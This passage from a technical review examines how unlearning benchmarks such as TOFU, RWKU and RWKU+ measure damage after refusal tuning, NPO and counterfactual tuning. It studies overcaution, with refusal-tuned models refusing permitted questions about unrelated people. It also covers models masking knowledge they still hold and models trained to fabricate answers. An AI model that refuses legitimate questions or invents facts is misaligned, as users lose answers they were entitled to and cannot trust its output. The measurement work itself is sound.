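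Two later papers report all nine scores. Yuan and colleagues used the Llama-2-7B chat model. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and averaged five runs. The table shows their results for the 10% forget set, with negative preference optimization (NPO) for comparison.

| Set and score | Yuan: refusal tuning | Yuan: NPO | Block: before unlearning | Block: refusal tuning | Block: NPO |
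|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set: ROUGE | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.995 | 0.509 | 0.542 |
| Retain set: probability | 0.834 | 0.330 | 0.991 | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| Retain set: truth score | 0.427 | 0.353 | 0.531 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Real authors: ROUGE | 0.015 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.271 | 0.416 |
| Real authors: probability | 0.452 | 0.446 | 0.409 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Real authors: truth score | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.506 |
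| World facts: ROUGE | 0.029 | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.655 | 0.664 |
| World facts: probability | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.479 | 0.431 | 0.422 |
| World facts: truth score | 0.535 | 0.572 | 0.625 | 0.586 | 0.569 |
| Harmonic mean of the nine | 0.076 | 0.489 | 0.637 | 0.465 | 0.493 |

(Yuan and colleagues' own utility score pools six measures per set, so the last row applies TOFU's formula to their nine scores.)

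Their refusal-tuned model fits the prediction almost perfectly. Its ROUGE is close to zero on real authors and world facts and low on the retain set, but it still assigns a probability of 0.834 to the right answers about retained authors. Its other scores on real authors and world facts are nearly the same as those of the NPO model, which answered most of those questions correctly. With the improved refusal tuning, ROUGE was 0.71 on the retain set, 0.91 on real authors and 0.89 on world facts. Ordinary refusal tuning had evidently blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

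The pattern is weaker in Block and colleagues' experiment. ROUGE on real authors falls from 0.949 to 0.271 while the probability and truth score hardly move, as predicted. But the probability of the right answer on the retain set also falls, from 0.991 to 0.656. This is probably because they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Here it makes "I don't know" more probable and the original answer less probable, so it combines refusal tuning with suppression. Yuan and colleagues also tried two versions of DPO, which gave retain-set probabilities of 0.61 and 0.48, compared with 0.83 for plain refusal tuning.

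Lower ROUGE scores account for most of the utility that Block and colleagues' model lost. If the three ROUGE scores returned to their original values and the other six scores stayed the same, utility would rise from 0.465 to about 0.59, close to the original 0.637.

The damage from refusal tuning doesn't always shrink as questions get further from the unlearned authors. In both experiments, models did worst on real authors, below the invented authors in the retain set, probably because the retain loss trains the model to keep answering questions about invented authors but doesn't do the same for real ones. When Yuan and colleagues' model had unlearned only 1% of the authors, it did worst on the retain set, as expected, with a ROUGE of 0.47 there and 0.87 on both real authors and world facts. The real-authors set is therefore useful for checking whether refusals have spread to a whole subject.

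None of these scores counts refusals directly. Yuan and colleagues report that, after refusal tuning on the 5% forget set, the model answered most retained questions with stock refusals. Gu and colleagues count refusals, but on questions about hazardous knowledge rather than on TOFU's sets. A low ROUGE score is only indirect evidence of refusal, and the score depends on how the model phrases a refusal. *REDaCT* (2026), which uses a version of TOFU for reasoning models, finds that a refusal that repeats the author's name can score between 0.20 and 0.40 against a biographical answer. TOFU's stock refusals name nobody, so they score near zero. A model that repeats the author's name when it refuses would thus appear to have kept more of its knowledge about retained authors than one that uses the stock refusals.

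### Suppression can leave the same profile

The separate scores distinguish refusal tuning from NPO in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. On questions about retained authors, the NPO model's answers contain more of the right words than the refusal-tuned model's, but it gives the right sentence a much lower probability (0.330 against 0.834). NPO barely changes performance on real authors and world facts.

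In Block and colleagues' experiment, a reader could not tell from the scores alone which model went through refusal tuning and which went through NPO. The two methods differ by at most 0.06 on eight of the nine scores, and only ROUGE on real authors differs clearly. Comparing ROUGE with probability can therefore identify a model that went through plain refusal tuning, but it is not a general test for refusals.

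ROUGE can also miss made-up content. Yuan and colleagues used another model to check whether each answer about retained authors contained only information that follows from the reference answer. After unlearning 1% of the authors with NPO, ROUGE was 0.87, but only 34% of the answers passed. After DPO refusal tuning, ROUGE was 0.89 and 95% passed. The NPO model apparently gave most of the expected words and then added content of its own. Short or vague answers can pass this check easily because they contain little that could be wrong. When NPO was used to unlearn 10% of the authors, ROUGE fell to 0.42, but the share of answers that passed rose to 61%.

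Relative probabilities can even improve while the answers get worse. In the same study, gradient difference on the 10% forget set produced the highest probability and truth score on real authors of all nine methods, at 0.64 and 0.80, but its ROUGE on that set was only 0.57, against 0.91 for the improved refusal tuning. Relative probabilities also have a high floor. The GA model whose ROUGE was 0 on all three sets still had relative probabilities of 0.24 and 0.26, about what an even spread over four choices would give. Block and colleagues' intact model reached only 0.41 and 0.48, so a working model scores only slightly higher than a broken one.

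Block and colleagues consider model utility unreliable because it can exceed the original model's score without better answers. UnDIAL, a suppression-style method, raised model utility from 0.637 to 0.697 on the 10% split, although its answers appear slightly worse on the three ROUGE scores combined. They propose MU-ROUGE, the harmonic mean of only the three ROUGE scores. By this measure, the UnDIAL model fell from 0.948 to 0.927 and the refusal-tuned model fell from 0.948 to 0.413. MU-ROUGE more closely reflects the answers users receive, but it leaves out the probabilities, which can help explain a fall. Conversely, their own method flattens the model's probabilities, so the probability of the right answers about retained authors fell to 0.423 while ROUGE on those questions stayed at 0.992.

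### Counterfactual tuning with AltPO

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, a form of counterfactual tuning. The model first generates five plausible alternative answers to each question in the forget set. For example, one TOFU author's father is a civil engineer, and the alternatives make him a florist, a chef, a dentist or an audiologist. The model is then trained to prefer these answers to the original, with a retain loss to preserve its answers about the other authors.

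| Forget set | Before unlearning | AltPO | DPO refusal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

These are model utility scores for Llama-2-7B, averaged over three runs. Mekala and colleagues show the nine parts of the score only as curves. In *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters had a utility of 0.60 before it unlearned 10% of the authors. Afterwards, its utility was 0.57 with AltPO, 0.55 with plain refusal tuning and 0.52 with the DPO version.

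So AltPO reduces utility less than refusal tuning does in both studies, and the totals don't show the predicted failure on both kinds of score. A model trained to give false answers about 20 authors won't necessarily give them about the other 180. Mekala and colleagues attribute much of this to the retain loss. They note that a similar method in the RWKU paper, which had no retain loss, led models to make things up about people outside the forget set. The totals are weaker evidence than nine separate scores would be, because a rise in relative probability could offset a fall in ROUGE, as it did for UnDIAL.

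Model utility also leaves out the forget set, so the false answers that AltPO teaches do not lower the score. Mekala and colleagues object to this omission because it hides gibberish rather than because it hides falsehoods. After gradient difference on the 10% forget set, utility was 0.64, higher than before unlearning, yet GPT-4o mini judged only 1% of the answers to forgotten questions to be coherent and consistent with the question. The figure was 20% for NPO, 65% for refusal tuning and 86% for AltPO. Their criteria accept both clear refusals and plausible inventions, so the 86% is not evidence that the model answers honestly.

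### Can 117 easy questions show a modest change?

The world-facts questions are easy. Block and colleagues' model had a ROUGE score of 0.905 on them before unlearning, and well-known facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower are probably among the last that a damaged model loses. The questions can still detect severe damage, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the score fell to 0.029.

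Small changes are hard to detect with only 117 questions. Each question is worth 0.85 percentage points, and at an accuracy of about 90% the standard error is nearly 3 points. Comparing the same questions before and after unlearning helps, because only the answers that change matter. Even then, a model would have to lose at least six correct answers and gain none, a drop of about 5 points, for a simple sign test to reach the 0.05 threshold. Rare refusals can also go undetected, since a model that refuses 1% of such questions has a 31% chance of refusing none of the 117.

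Model utility is even less sensitive to a few lost answers. If Block and colleagues' original model lost six correct answers on world facts and nothing else changed, its ROUGE score on those questions would fall from 0.905 to about 0.854, but its model utility would fall only from 0.637 to 0.634.

In Yuan and colleagues' results for the 1% forget set, scores on world facts barely distinguished the nine unlearning methods. ROUGE ranged from 0.858 to 0.882, a difference of less than three questions, while ROUGE on the retain set ranged from 0.47 to 0.89. The world-facts scores were stable partly because ROUGE recall ignores anything a model adds after the right word. On the same 117 questions, about half of the answers passed the check for unsupported content after NPO, compared with about 80% after the improved refusal tuning.

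## RWKU's neighbor questions and its truthfulness and factuality tests

TOFU's world-facts questions have little to do with the forgotten authors. RWKU, the benchmark about real public figures, has questions about topics closely related to the person the model should forget, where refusals and false answers are most likely to spread.

To build *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. They chose the subjects of the neighbor set from the related people, films and companies linked on those pages. GPT-4 then wrote questions from the subjects' Wikipedia pages. Jin and colleagues kept the questions that Llama-3 8B could answer and checked them by hand. The neighbor set has 11,379 questions, about 57 per person.

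RWKU's main example is Stephen King. After unlearning him, a model shouldn't be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

About half of the neighbor questions are fill-in-the-blank (FB) items, sentences with a word or phrase missing. For example, one gives the director of *The Shining* as "___ Kubrick", and the model has to supply "Stanley". The rest are question-answer (QA) items, such as who plays the smuggler Red in *The Shawshank Redemption*. Jin and colleagues score both forms with ROUGE-L recall. The expected answers are names, dates and short phrases, so the score is close to accuracy, as it is on TOFU's world facts. Neither form alone can separate refusals from false answers, but comparing the two can hint at which the model is giving.

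The line between neighbor questions and questions about the target is unclear in places. One FB neighbor item about *The Shawshank Redemption* asks for a missing word in the title of the novella behind the film, which King wrote. A model that had thoroughly forgotten King might reasonably fail it. Conversely, one of the questions meant to test whether a model has forgotten King asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, because the book influenced him. A model wrongly loses marks for giving the correct answer, William Golding.

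RWKU gives the developer only each person's name and a short description, with no text to forget and no retain data. Jin and colleagues therefore used the original model to generate training texts about each person. None of the methods they tested had a retain loss, so their results show how far the damage from unlearning spreads without one.

### Refusal tuning and counterfactual tuning on Llama-3

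Jin and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table shows the versions that train all of the model's weights and two methods that don't change them.

| Method | Forget FB | Forget QA | Neighbor FB | Neighbor QA | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 |
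| Refusal tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 34.9 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual tuning (DPO) | 46.3 | 38.5 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 31.5 | 25.8 |
| GA | 39.1 | 31.6 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 34.9 | 41.2 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 65.0 | 46.5 | 36.4 | 48.2 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 46.2 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 17.9 |

The last two columns come from older tests unrelated to the person the model is supposed to forget. TruthfulQA is meant to measure whether the model's answers have become less truthful, and TriviaQA whether it can still answer general factual questions.

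After refusal tuning, the model kept 91% of its neighbor score on FB items but only 53% on QA items. Both forms draw on the same neighbors, so the model must still have most of the knowledge but apparently doesn't give it when asked directly. This is because the training consisted of questions about the famous person, each followed by a refusal, and a sentence with a blank in it doesn't look much like those questions.

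The few answers that Jin and colleagues print fit this reading. After refusal tuning to forget the investor Mark Cuban, the model still correctly filled in the former name of his company Broadcast.com, but it wrote "NOANSWER" when asked how much Yahoo! paid for the company. Another model, trained to forget Taylor Swift, gave an unwarranted refusal when asked for the title of Zayn Malik's first solo album, saying it didn't have the answer.

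The scores also give a rough estimate of how often the model refused. If a refusal always scores 0 and the model refused questions it could answer as often as questions it couldn't, a refusal rate of about 47% would explain the fall from 85.3 to 45.6. If QA items also had the 9% loss seen on FB items, the rate would be about 41%.

Counterfactual tuning produced a different pattern of scores. Jin and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer invented biographies of the person to factual ones. The tuned model kept 62% of its neighbor score on FB items and 60% on QA items, and its TriviaQA score halved. A habit of refusing questions would not have lowered the FB score, so lost or falsified knowledge better explains the drop. Jin and colleagues also think that rewarding the model for fabrication encouraged it to make things up elsewhere. In one of their examples, the model wrote that Broadcast.com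 used to be called Broadcast.com, Inc.

Both readings are inferences, because RWKU reports no refusal count. Jin and colleagues write that refusal tuning usually leads to refusals, and that GA, NPO and counterfactual tuning tend to produce wrong answers. They support this only with a small set of printed answers. Ye and colleagues interpret their own RWKU results the same way.

The forget columns show the same gap between the two forms, but it means something different there. Refusals are acceptable on questions about the forgotten person, so the QA score of 13.4 looks like a success, but the FB score was still 72.7. When the model had to complete a sentence about Cuban's birthplace, it correctly wrote "Pittsburgh". A large gap on the forget set therefore suggests that a model is masking what it knows, while a large gap on the neighbor set suggests that it is over-refusing, and this refusal-tuned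 model did both.

### Other causes of a gap between the two forms

Fill-in-the-blank items are easier for Llama-3 than question-answer items because the rest of the sentence provides so many clues. Before unlearning, the model scored 10.3 points higher on them. The gap was 41 points after refusal tuning, compared with 6 to 11 points after gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, counterfactual tuning and representation engineering. A damaged model might also lose the harder question-answer items first, which would widen the gap without any refusals, but that didn't happen in these experiments.

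In-context unlearning shows that refusals can occur without a large gap between FB and QA results. The method only adds an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the person. The weights don't change, so no knowledge can be lost, yet the neighbor score fell to 65.0 on FB items and 46.5 on QA items. This pattern is closer to counterfactual tuning than to refusal tuning. In the printed answers, the model often answers that it is unfamiliar with the subject, even on fill-in-the-blank items. Its refusals don't depend on the question format, as they must for the comparison of FB and QA to work.

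A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the gap might come from the format of the training data rather than from refusals. Among the methods in the table that change the weights, only refusal tuning trained on questions, while the others trained on biographies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *From Anchors to Supervision*, because they ran suppression methods on question-answer pairs. They tested Llama-2-7B on eight of RWKU's famous people, using NPO on ELUDe, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. The neighbor score fell from 63.1 to 48.3 on FB items (77% retained) and from 74.8 to 42.4 on QA items (57% retained).

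NPO doesn't train on refusals, though a chat model could still start refusing when its usual answers become improbable. The format of the training data probably explains part of the gap in both experiments. But FB scores fell considerably in Li and colleagues' experiment and hardly at all after refusal tuning on Llama-3. A collapse in the QA score is therefore good evidence of unwarranted refusals only when the FB score is nearly intact. If both scores fall and QA falls further, a tester has to read the answers to see whether the model refused.

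The amount of training also matters. Jin and colleagues repeated refusal tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. The QA score on the forgotten person fell from 76.4 to 49.6, so the model had probably begun refusing many of those questions. But on the neighbor set, it scored 87.3 on FB items and 74.1 on QA. The gap between the FB and QA scores had widened by only 3 points, too little to identify refusals.

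### The same methods on Phi-3

Jin and colleagues also tested Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model with 3.8 billion parameters. Refusal tuning barely changed its scores. The neighbor scores rose from 56.2 to 57.2 on FB items and from 61.4 to 61.5 on QA items, and the TriviaQA score rose from 15.1 to 15.4.

This result is consistent with the reading of the Llama-3 scores but gives it little support, because refusal tuning failed at its main task on Phi-3. The model scored 47.4 on QA items about the forgotten person before training and 46.6 after, so it evidently kept answering them. A model that hasn't learned to refuse questions about Stephen King wouldn't be expected to refuse questions about the films based on his books. The neighbor scores alone would therefore make refusal tuning look harmless when it had little effect at all.

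Counterfactual tuning did work on Phi-3, where the results partly matched the earlier pattern. The neighbor score fell from 56.2 to 41.4 on FB items and from 61.4 to 39.6 on QA items, but the TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1. On Llama-3, the TriviaQA score had halved, which was part of the evidence for lost or falsified knowledge.

Tests on Phi-3 are also less sensitive. Jin and colleagues selected the questions with Llama-3, and Phi-3 got four in ten neighbor questions wrong before unlearning, so a false answer afterwards may be one it would have given anyway.

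### TriviaQA scores and the length of answers

Phi-3's stable TriviaQA score may have to do with how RWKU scores the test. It uses F1, which combines the share of the right answer's words that the model gives with the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A correct two-word answer by itself has an F1 of 1. The same two words in an eight-word sentence have a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/8, so F1 is 0.4. ROUGE-L recall would be 1 for both answers.

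A talkative model can therefore do badly on TriviaQA while knowing the answers. Before any unlearning, Mistral-7B scored 20.0 and Llama-2-7B scored 41.5, although Mistral did slightly better on the neighbor set (68.4 against 64.1). Phi-3's score of 15.1 is also suspiciously low, since Li and colleagues, who also use RWKU's tests, report 39.9 for the same model before unlearning. The choice of people to forget can't explain the difference, because TriviaQA isn't about them and the model hadn't yet been trained to forget anyone. The prompt or another part of the set-up probably explains it.

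This also helps explain why refusal tuning raised Llama-3's TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 59.3. Training on short refusals may have taught the model to be brief. RWKU's prompt also includes several trivia questions with answers of a few words, which encourages similarly short answers. In Yuan and colleagues' test, by contrast, even the improved refusal tuning lowered TriviaQA accuracy. A stable or rising TriviaQA score therefore doesn't rule out unwarranted refusals.

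RWKU's fluency score supports the idea that answers became shorter. Jin and colleagues give the model general instructions and measure the variety of two- and three-word sequences in its replies. Short or repetitive replies lower the score. It fell from 705.8 to 588.1 after refusal tuning, by far the largest drop in their Llama-3 results. Some of those replies may have been refusals of requests unrelated to the forgotten person, although brief answers would also lower the score.

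After counterfactual tuning, the fluency score rose to 725.9, the highest for any method on Llama-3. Longer answers may therefore explain part of the drop in the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8, but they can't explain the drop on the neighbor set, because ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalize extra words. The neighbor scores are better evidence that counterfactual tuning damaged the model's knowledge or its tendency to state it correctly.

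Li and colleagues' results show the same link between length and TriviaQA scores. They tested four sources of training questions on Llama-2, each with four suppression methods. TriviaQA scores rose only in the four runs, out of 16, with the lowest fluency scores. Gradient ascent probably did not teach the model new trivia.

### What TruthfulQA can't detect

TruthfulQA's questions tempt people, and models trained on people's writing, to repeat common misconceptions. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting false answer is that you may get arthritis. RWKU uses the MC1 version, in which the model must choose between one true answer and several false ones. The model gets the point if it gives the true answer the highest probability.

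The model only ranks listed answers in this test, so it cannot refuse. Refusal tuning can leave that ranking unchanged, just as it can leave the truth ratio unchanged. The test also does not detect invented details, because a model that makes up the price of a company or the parents of an author can still rank the true answer about knuckles first.

Refusal tuning and NPO each left Llama-3 with a TruthfulQA score of 34.9. But in the printed answers, the refusal-tuned model refuses to answer what Yahoo! paid for Broadcast.com, while the NPO model answers that Yahoo! never bought it.

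Representation engineering gives a more extreme example. Jin and colleagues recorded the model's activations after telling it either that it knew the person very well and should be accurate, or that it didn't know the person and should feel free to fabricate. They then used the difference between the activations to push the model toward the second state while it answered. Its TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 17.9, and both neighbor scores fell by more than half. TruthfulQA is a poor test for this kind of fabrication, since the model's score on it rose slightly, from 36.8 to 37.6.

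In Li and colleagues' experiments, TruthfulQA scores tended to rise as factual performance got worse. NPO with the ELUDe questions cut Llama-2's TriviaQA score from 40.6 to 15.3, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 28.8 to 35.3. On Phi-3, the TriviaQA score fell from 39.9 to 15.5 and the TruthfulQA score rose from 37.8 to 44.8. Across both models, TriviaQA scores fell in 23 of the 32 runs, and TruthfulQA scores rose in 22 of those 23 and stayed the same in the other. The direction is consistent, although the runs share models and questions and so are not independent evidence.

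Suppression makes familiar statements less probable. Many people write down misconceptions, so suppression could reduce the probability of the false answers in TruthfulQA more than that of the true ones, which are often dry and cautious. If so, a rising score partly reflects damage to the model.

*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports another such case. It studies models that write by filling in masked positions in parallel instead of predicting one token after another. One of these models, Dream, scored 75.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. After a weighted form of gradient ascent, it scored 23.6%, no better than guessing, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 27.3% to 32.0%, the highest in that column.

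TruthfulQA does detect some kinds of damage. Counterfactual tuning lowered the score from 36.8 to 31.5 on Llama-3, the largest drop on that model, which agrees with the neighbor scores. But the score has little room to fall, because blind guessing would score somewhere above 20. Even a Llama-3 reduced to guessing would lose only about 15 points.

### Fifty questions per person

For each forgotten person, Jin and colleagues draw 50 TruthfulQA questions and 100 TriviaQA questions. The standard error of a single model's TruthfulQA score is then:

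√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.368 × 0.632 / 50) ≈ 0.068

The standard error on TruthfulQA is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction. If a developer unlearned one person and the TruthfulQA score fell from 37 to 31, the change could easily be due to chance. On TriviaQA, the standard error is at most about 5 points.

The published figures are averages over 100 people. Averaging makes them more representative of TruthfulQA only if the questions differ from person to person, which they evidently do. If everyone got the same 50 questions, each would be worth 2 points and the untouched Llama-3 model's score would be a multiple of 2, but it is 36.8.

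With 100 different draws, the standard error of the average falls to roughly 0.7 points, so the 5.3-point drop after counterfactual tuning is clearly real. The 0.8-point rise after representation engineering is too small to distinguish from no change, which is still strange for a model whose TriviaQA score had fallen by two thirds. Jin and colleagues don't report error bars, but they list the untouched Llama-3 model's TruthfulQA score as 36.8 in one place and 37.5 in another, which hints at the amount of noise.

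Averaging doesn't reduce every kind of uncertainty. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so 5,000 draws use each one about six times. For measuring how a model handles misconceptions in general, those 817 are themselves a sample, and a score near 37 has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Adding more people to forget won't reduce that error, although comparing the same questions before and after unlearning is more precise than this figure suggests. An average also doesn't show how unlearning affected the one model a developer will use, which is still tested on only 50 questions.

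Later papers often test fewer people because each person requires a separate training run. Li and colleagues averaged over eight people. At 50 questions each, the total is 400 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for a TruthfulQA score near 29. They found increases of 6.5 and 7 points after NPO, which are about twice the standard error of the difference, even if one ignores that the same questions may appear before and after unlearning. Lee and colleagues used ten people, so their figures are only slightly more precise.

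The neighbor set has a similar limit, with about 29 FB items and 28 QA items per person. For one refusal-tuned model with a QA score near 46, the standard error would be about 9 points. The 41-point gap between FB and QA would still be visible, but a gap of 15 or 20 points might be due to chance.

### RWKU's columns in papers from 2026

Li and colleagues report all of RWKU's columns and add no label for refusals. Their method has the model produce its own questions about the person to be forgotten, so nobody has to hand over private data. With NPO on Llama-2, it lowered the combined neighbor score from 69.0 to 40.4 and TriviaQA from 40.6 to 16.6. They conclude that the method preserves overall utility, by which they mean in comparison with the ELUDe questions, which gave similar figures. A user would still notice the loss, but the columns don't show whether they would mostly get refusals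 or false answers.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes its data on real people from RWKU but measures forgetting mainly by the probability of the forgotten answers. It checks for side effects with MMLU and a measure of how much the model's predictions change on Wikipedia text.

Lee and colleagues report RWKU's neighbor, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA scores, again without labeling refusals. Their results suggest that a fall on both forms of neighbor question may also mean that some answers have become gibberish rather than false statements. After GA on LLaDA, another model that fills in masked positions, the neighbor score fell from 55.1 to 24.6 on FB items and from 37.2 to 19.8 on QA items, while TriviaQA fell only from 36.7 to 35.3. This pattern suggests a local loss of knowledge, but the paper's sample answer to a question about Bruce Lee, the person the model should forget, is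 a jumble of broken words. NPO produced similar output.

Their own method trains the model to answer as if it couldn't see the question. At one setting, the model produced both a refusal and a wrong answer, which a refusal label would separate. It said it had no specific information when asked about a book by one of TOFU's invented authors, but named Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee when asked who starred in *Enter the Dragon*. Lee and colleagues point out that summary scores can fail to distinguish between refusals, corrupted text and fluent wrong answers.

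## Hallucination scores on unrelated questions: HaluEval and RWKU+

RWKU's neighbor scores fall when a model stops giving correct answers, no matter what it says instead. Ye and colleagues wanted to measure made-up content in answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten person. They suspected that training a model on invented facts about Stephen King also makes it more likely to invent things about other subjects. They call this effect hallucination spillover and compare it to the way refusals spread after refusal tuning.

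RWKU+ keeps RWKU's 200 people and its questions and adds new measures. Some of these concern training rather than testing, because they look for contradictions within the invented training texts. The researchers tested for spillover with HaluEval, an older hallucination benchmark. They applied seven unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct: gradient ascent (GA), negative preference optimization (NPO), two forms of refusal tuning and three forms of counterfactual tuning.

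### HaluEval's two kinds of samples

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 samples. 30,000 of them come from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and summarization, and each pairs a correct text with a false one. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each correct text and picked the more plausible one. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

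The other 5,000 samples are ChatGPT's replies to general requests, such as one for the oldest photo of a cat. Three people checked each reply for false, unverifiable or irrelevant content. By majority vote, they found hallucinations in 977 replies, or 19.5%. Li, Cheng and colleagues had chosen the requests on which ChatGPT's replies varied most, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

In the standard test, the model reads a question and a supplied answer, which may be correct or false, and judges whether the answer contains a hallucination. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduces prompts for this test that allow only "Yes" or "No". The score is the share of correct judgments. ChatGPT scored 62.59% on the question-answering part, where guessing would give about 50%, although it had written the false answers itself.

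A model's ability to spot false answers is a poor guide to how often it writes them. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 models on tasks including HaluEval's question-answering part, and found that models were better at judging factuality than at producing factual text. Models may also rely on shallow clues when judging answers. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on HaluEval whose F1 score on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 without the source text supplied with each question.

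Li, Cheng and colleagues also suggest having the model answer the benchmark's questions itself and having people check its answers. This is much closer to what researchers need to study spillover.

### Judging answers or writing them

Ye and colleagues don't specify which of these tests they ran, but they describe HaluEval as general user queries with labeled ChatGPT replies, which fits the 5,000 general samples. They report a "non-hallucination rate", R. For Llama-3, R was 0.708 before unlearning, 0.851 after plain refusal tuning, and 0.918 after the version that uses direct preference optimization (DPO).

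These two scores are too high for the yes-or-no test. A model that always answered "No" would get 80.5% on the general samples, the share of replies without hallucinations. To reach 91.8%, the refusal-tuned Llama would have to judge better than ChatGPT did with facts retrieved from Wikipedia (90.73%). Refusing to judge would hardly have raised its score, since the standard test seems to count anything other than "Yes" or "No" as wrong. That would explain why Alpaca, an early open model, scored only 6.68% on question answering.

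The scores also don't fit the results in *TruthFlow* (2025), where the same Llama-3 model wrote answers to questions from HaluEval's question-answering part and GPT-4 rated only 36.7% of its answers true. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset where answering requires combining several facts. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues had people check answers that three small open models, including a Llama-3 and a Mistral, gave to HotpotQA questions, and 72.3% of the answers contained hallucinations.

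The models most likely wrote their own replies to the general requests, and some rule or judge then labeled those replies. The original scores of 0.708 for Llama-3 and 0.819 for Mistral would then be close to ChatGPT's 0.805. Ye and colleagues also write about the models generating hallucinatory content, which suggests the same thing.

This is still an inference, and it affects what the scores mean. For example, Llama-3 scored 0.382 after one form of counterfactual tuning. If it was writing replies, well over half of them contained hallucinations. But if it was judging ChatGPT's replies, it could have gotten that score without inventing anything, by answering "Yes" to a random 69% of them. The rest of this section assumes that the models wrote replies.

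### Losses per unit of forgetting

A method can avoid side effects simply by changing the model very little. Ye and colleagues therefore divide each kind of damage by the amount of forgetting:

Retain Cost = loss of accuracy on retained questions ÷ loss of accuracy on forgotten questions

Hallucination Cost = fall in R ÷ loss of accuracy on forgotten questions

Lower is better for both. CFT, the simplest form of counterfactual tuning, continues the model's training on invented passages. On Llama-3, it reduced accuracy from 0.923 to 0.624 on forgotten questions and from 0.921 to 0.532 on retained ones. Its Retain Cost, the drop on retained questions divided by the drop on forgotten ones, is 0.389 / 0.299 = 1.30, so accuracy fell more on the questions the model should still be able to answer. The best method, GA, had a Retain Cost of 0.28.

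R fell from 0.708 to 0.382 in the same experiment, so the Hallucination Cost should be 0.326 / 0.299 = 1.09. Ye and colleagues report 1.235, a difference too large to come from rounding. They also report 0.499 instead of 0.467 for the DPO form of counterfactual tuning on Llama-3, while the other 12 values agree with their data. Both errors would disappear if the amount of forgetting were about 0.035 smaller, so the two values may be left over from an earlier run. CFT has the highest Hallucination Cost on Llama-3 either way.

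The table gives costs recalculated from the published scores. "Forgetting" is the loss of accuracy on forgotten questions.

| Method | Llama-3: forgetting | Llama-3: R | Llama-3: cost | Mistral: forgetting | Mistral: R | Mistral: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.708 | – | – | 0.819 | – |
| GA | 0.455 | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.535 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.572 | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.344 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
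| Refusal tuning | 0.406 | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.501 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| Refusal tuning (DPO) | 0.477 | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.243 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| Counterfactual tuning (CFT) | 0.299 | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.147 | 0.706 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual tuning (DPO) | 0.555 | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.499 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| AltPO | 0.643 | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.518 | 0.566 | 0.49 |

The ratio of R's drop to forgetting is unstable when a model has forgotten little. On Mistral, R fell by similar amounts after CFT (0.113) and the DPO form of refusal tuning (0.104), but CFT's ratio is nearly twice as high because the model forgot less. If CFT's forgetting had been 0.03 lower, its ratio would have been 0.97 instead of 0.77. The same change would have moved AltPO's ratio on Llama-3 only from 0.40 to 0.41. Ye and colleagues used a single random seed and report no error bars, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.03 is more than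 noise.

The ratio is also flawed when R goes up, because a method that seems to reduce hallucinations gets a better score for forgetting less. Refusal tuning on Llama-3, for example, has a ratio of −0.35. If the model had forgotten half as much and R had risen by the same amount, the ratio would have been −0.70, which counts as better.

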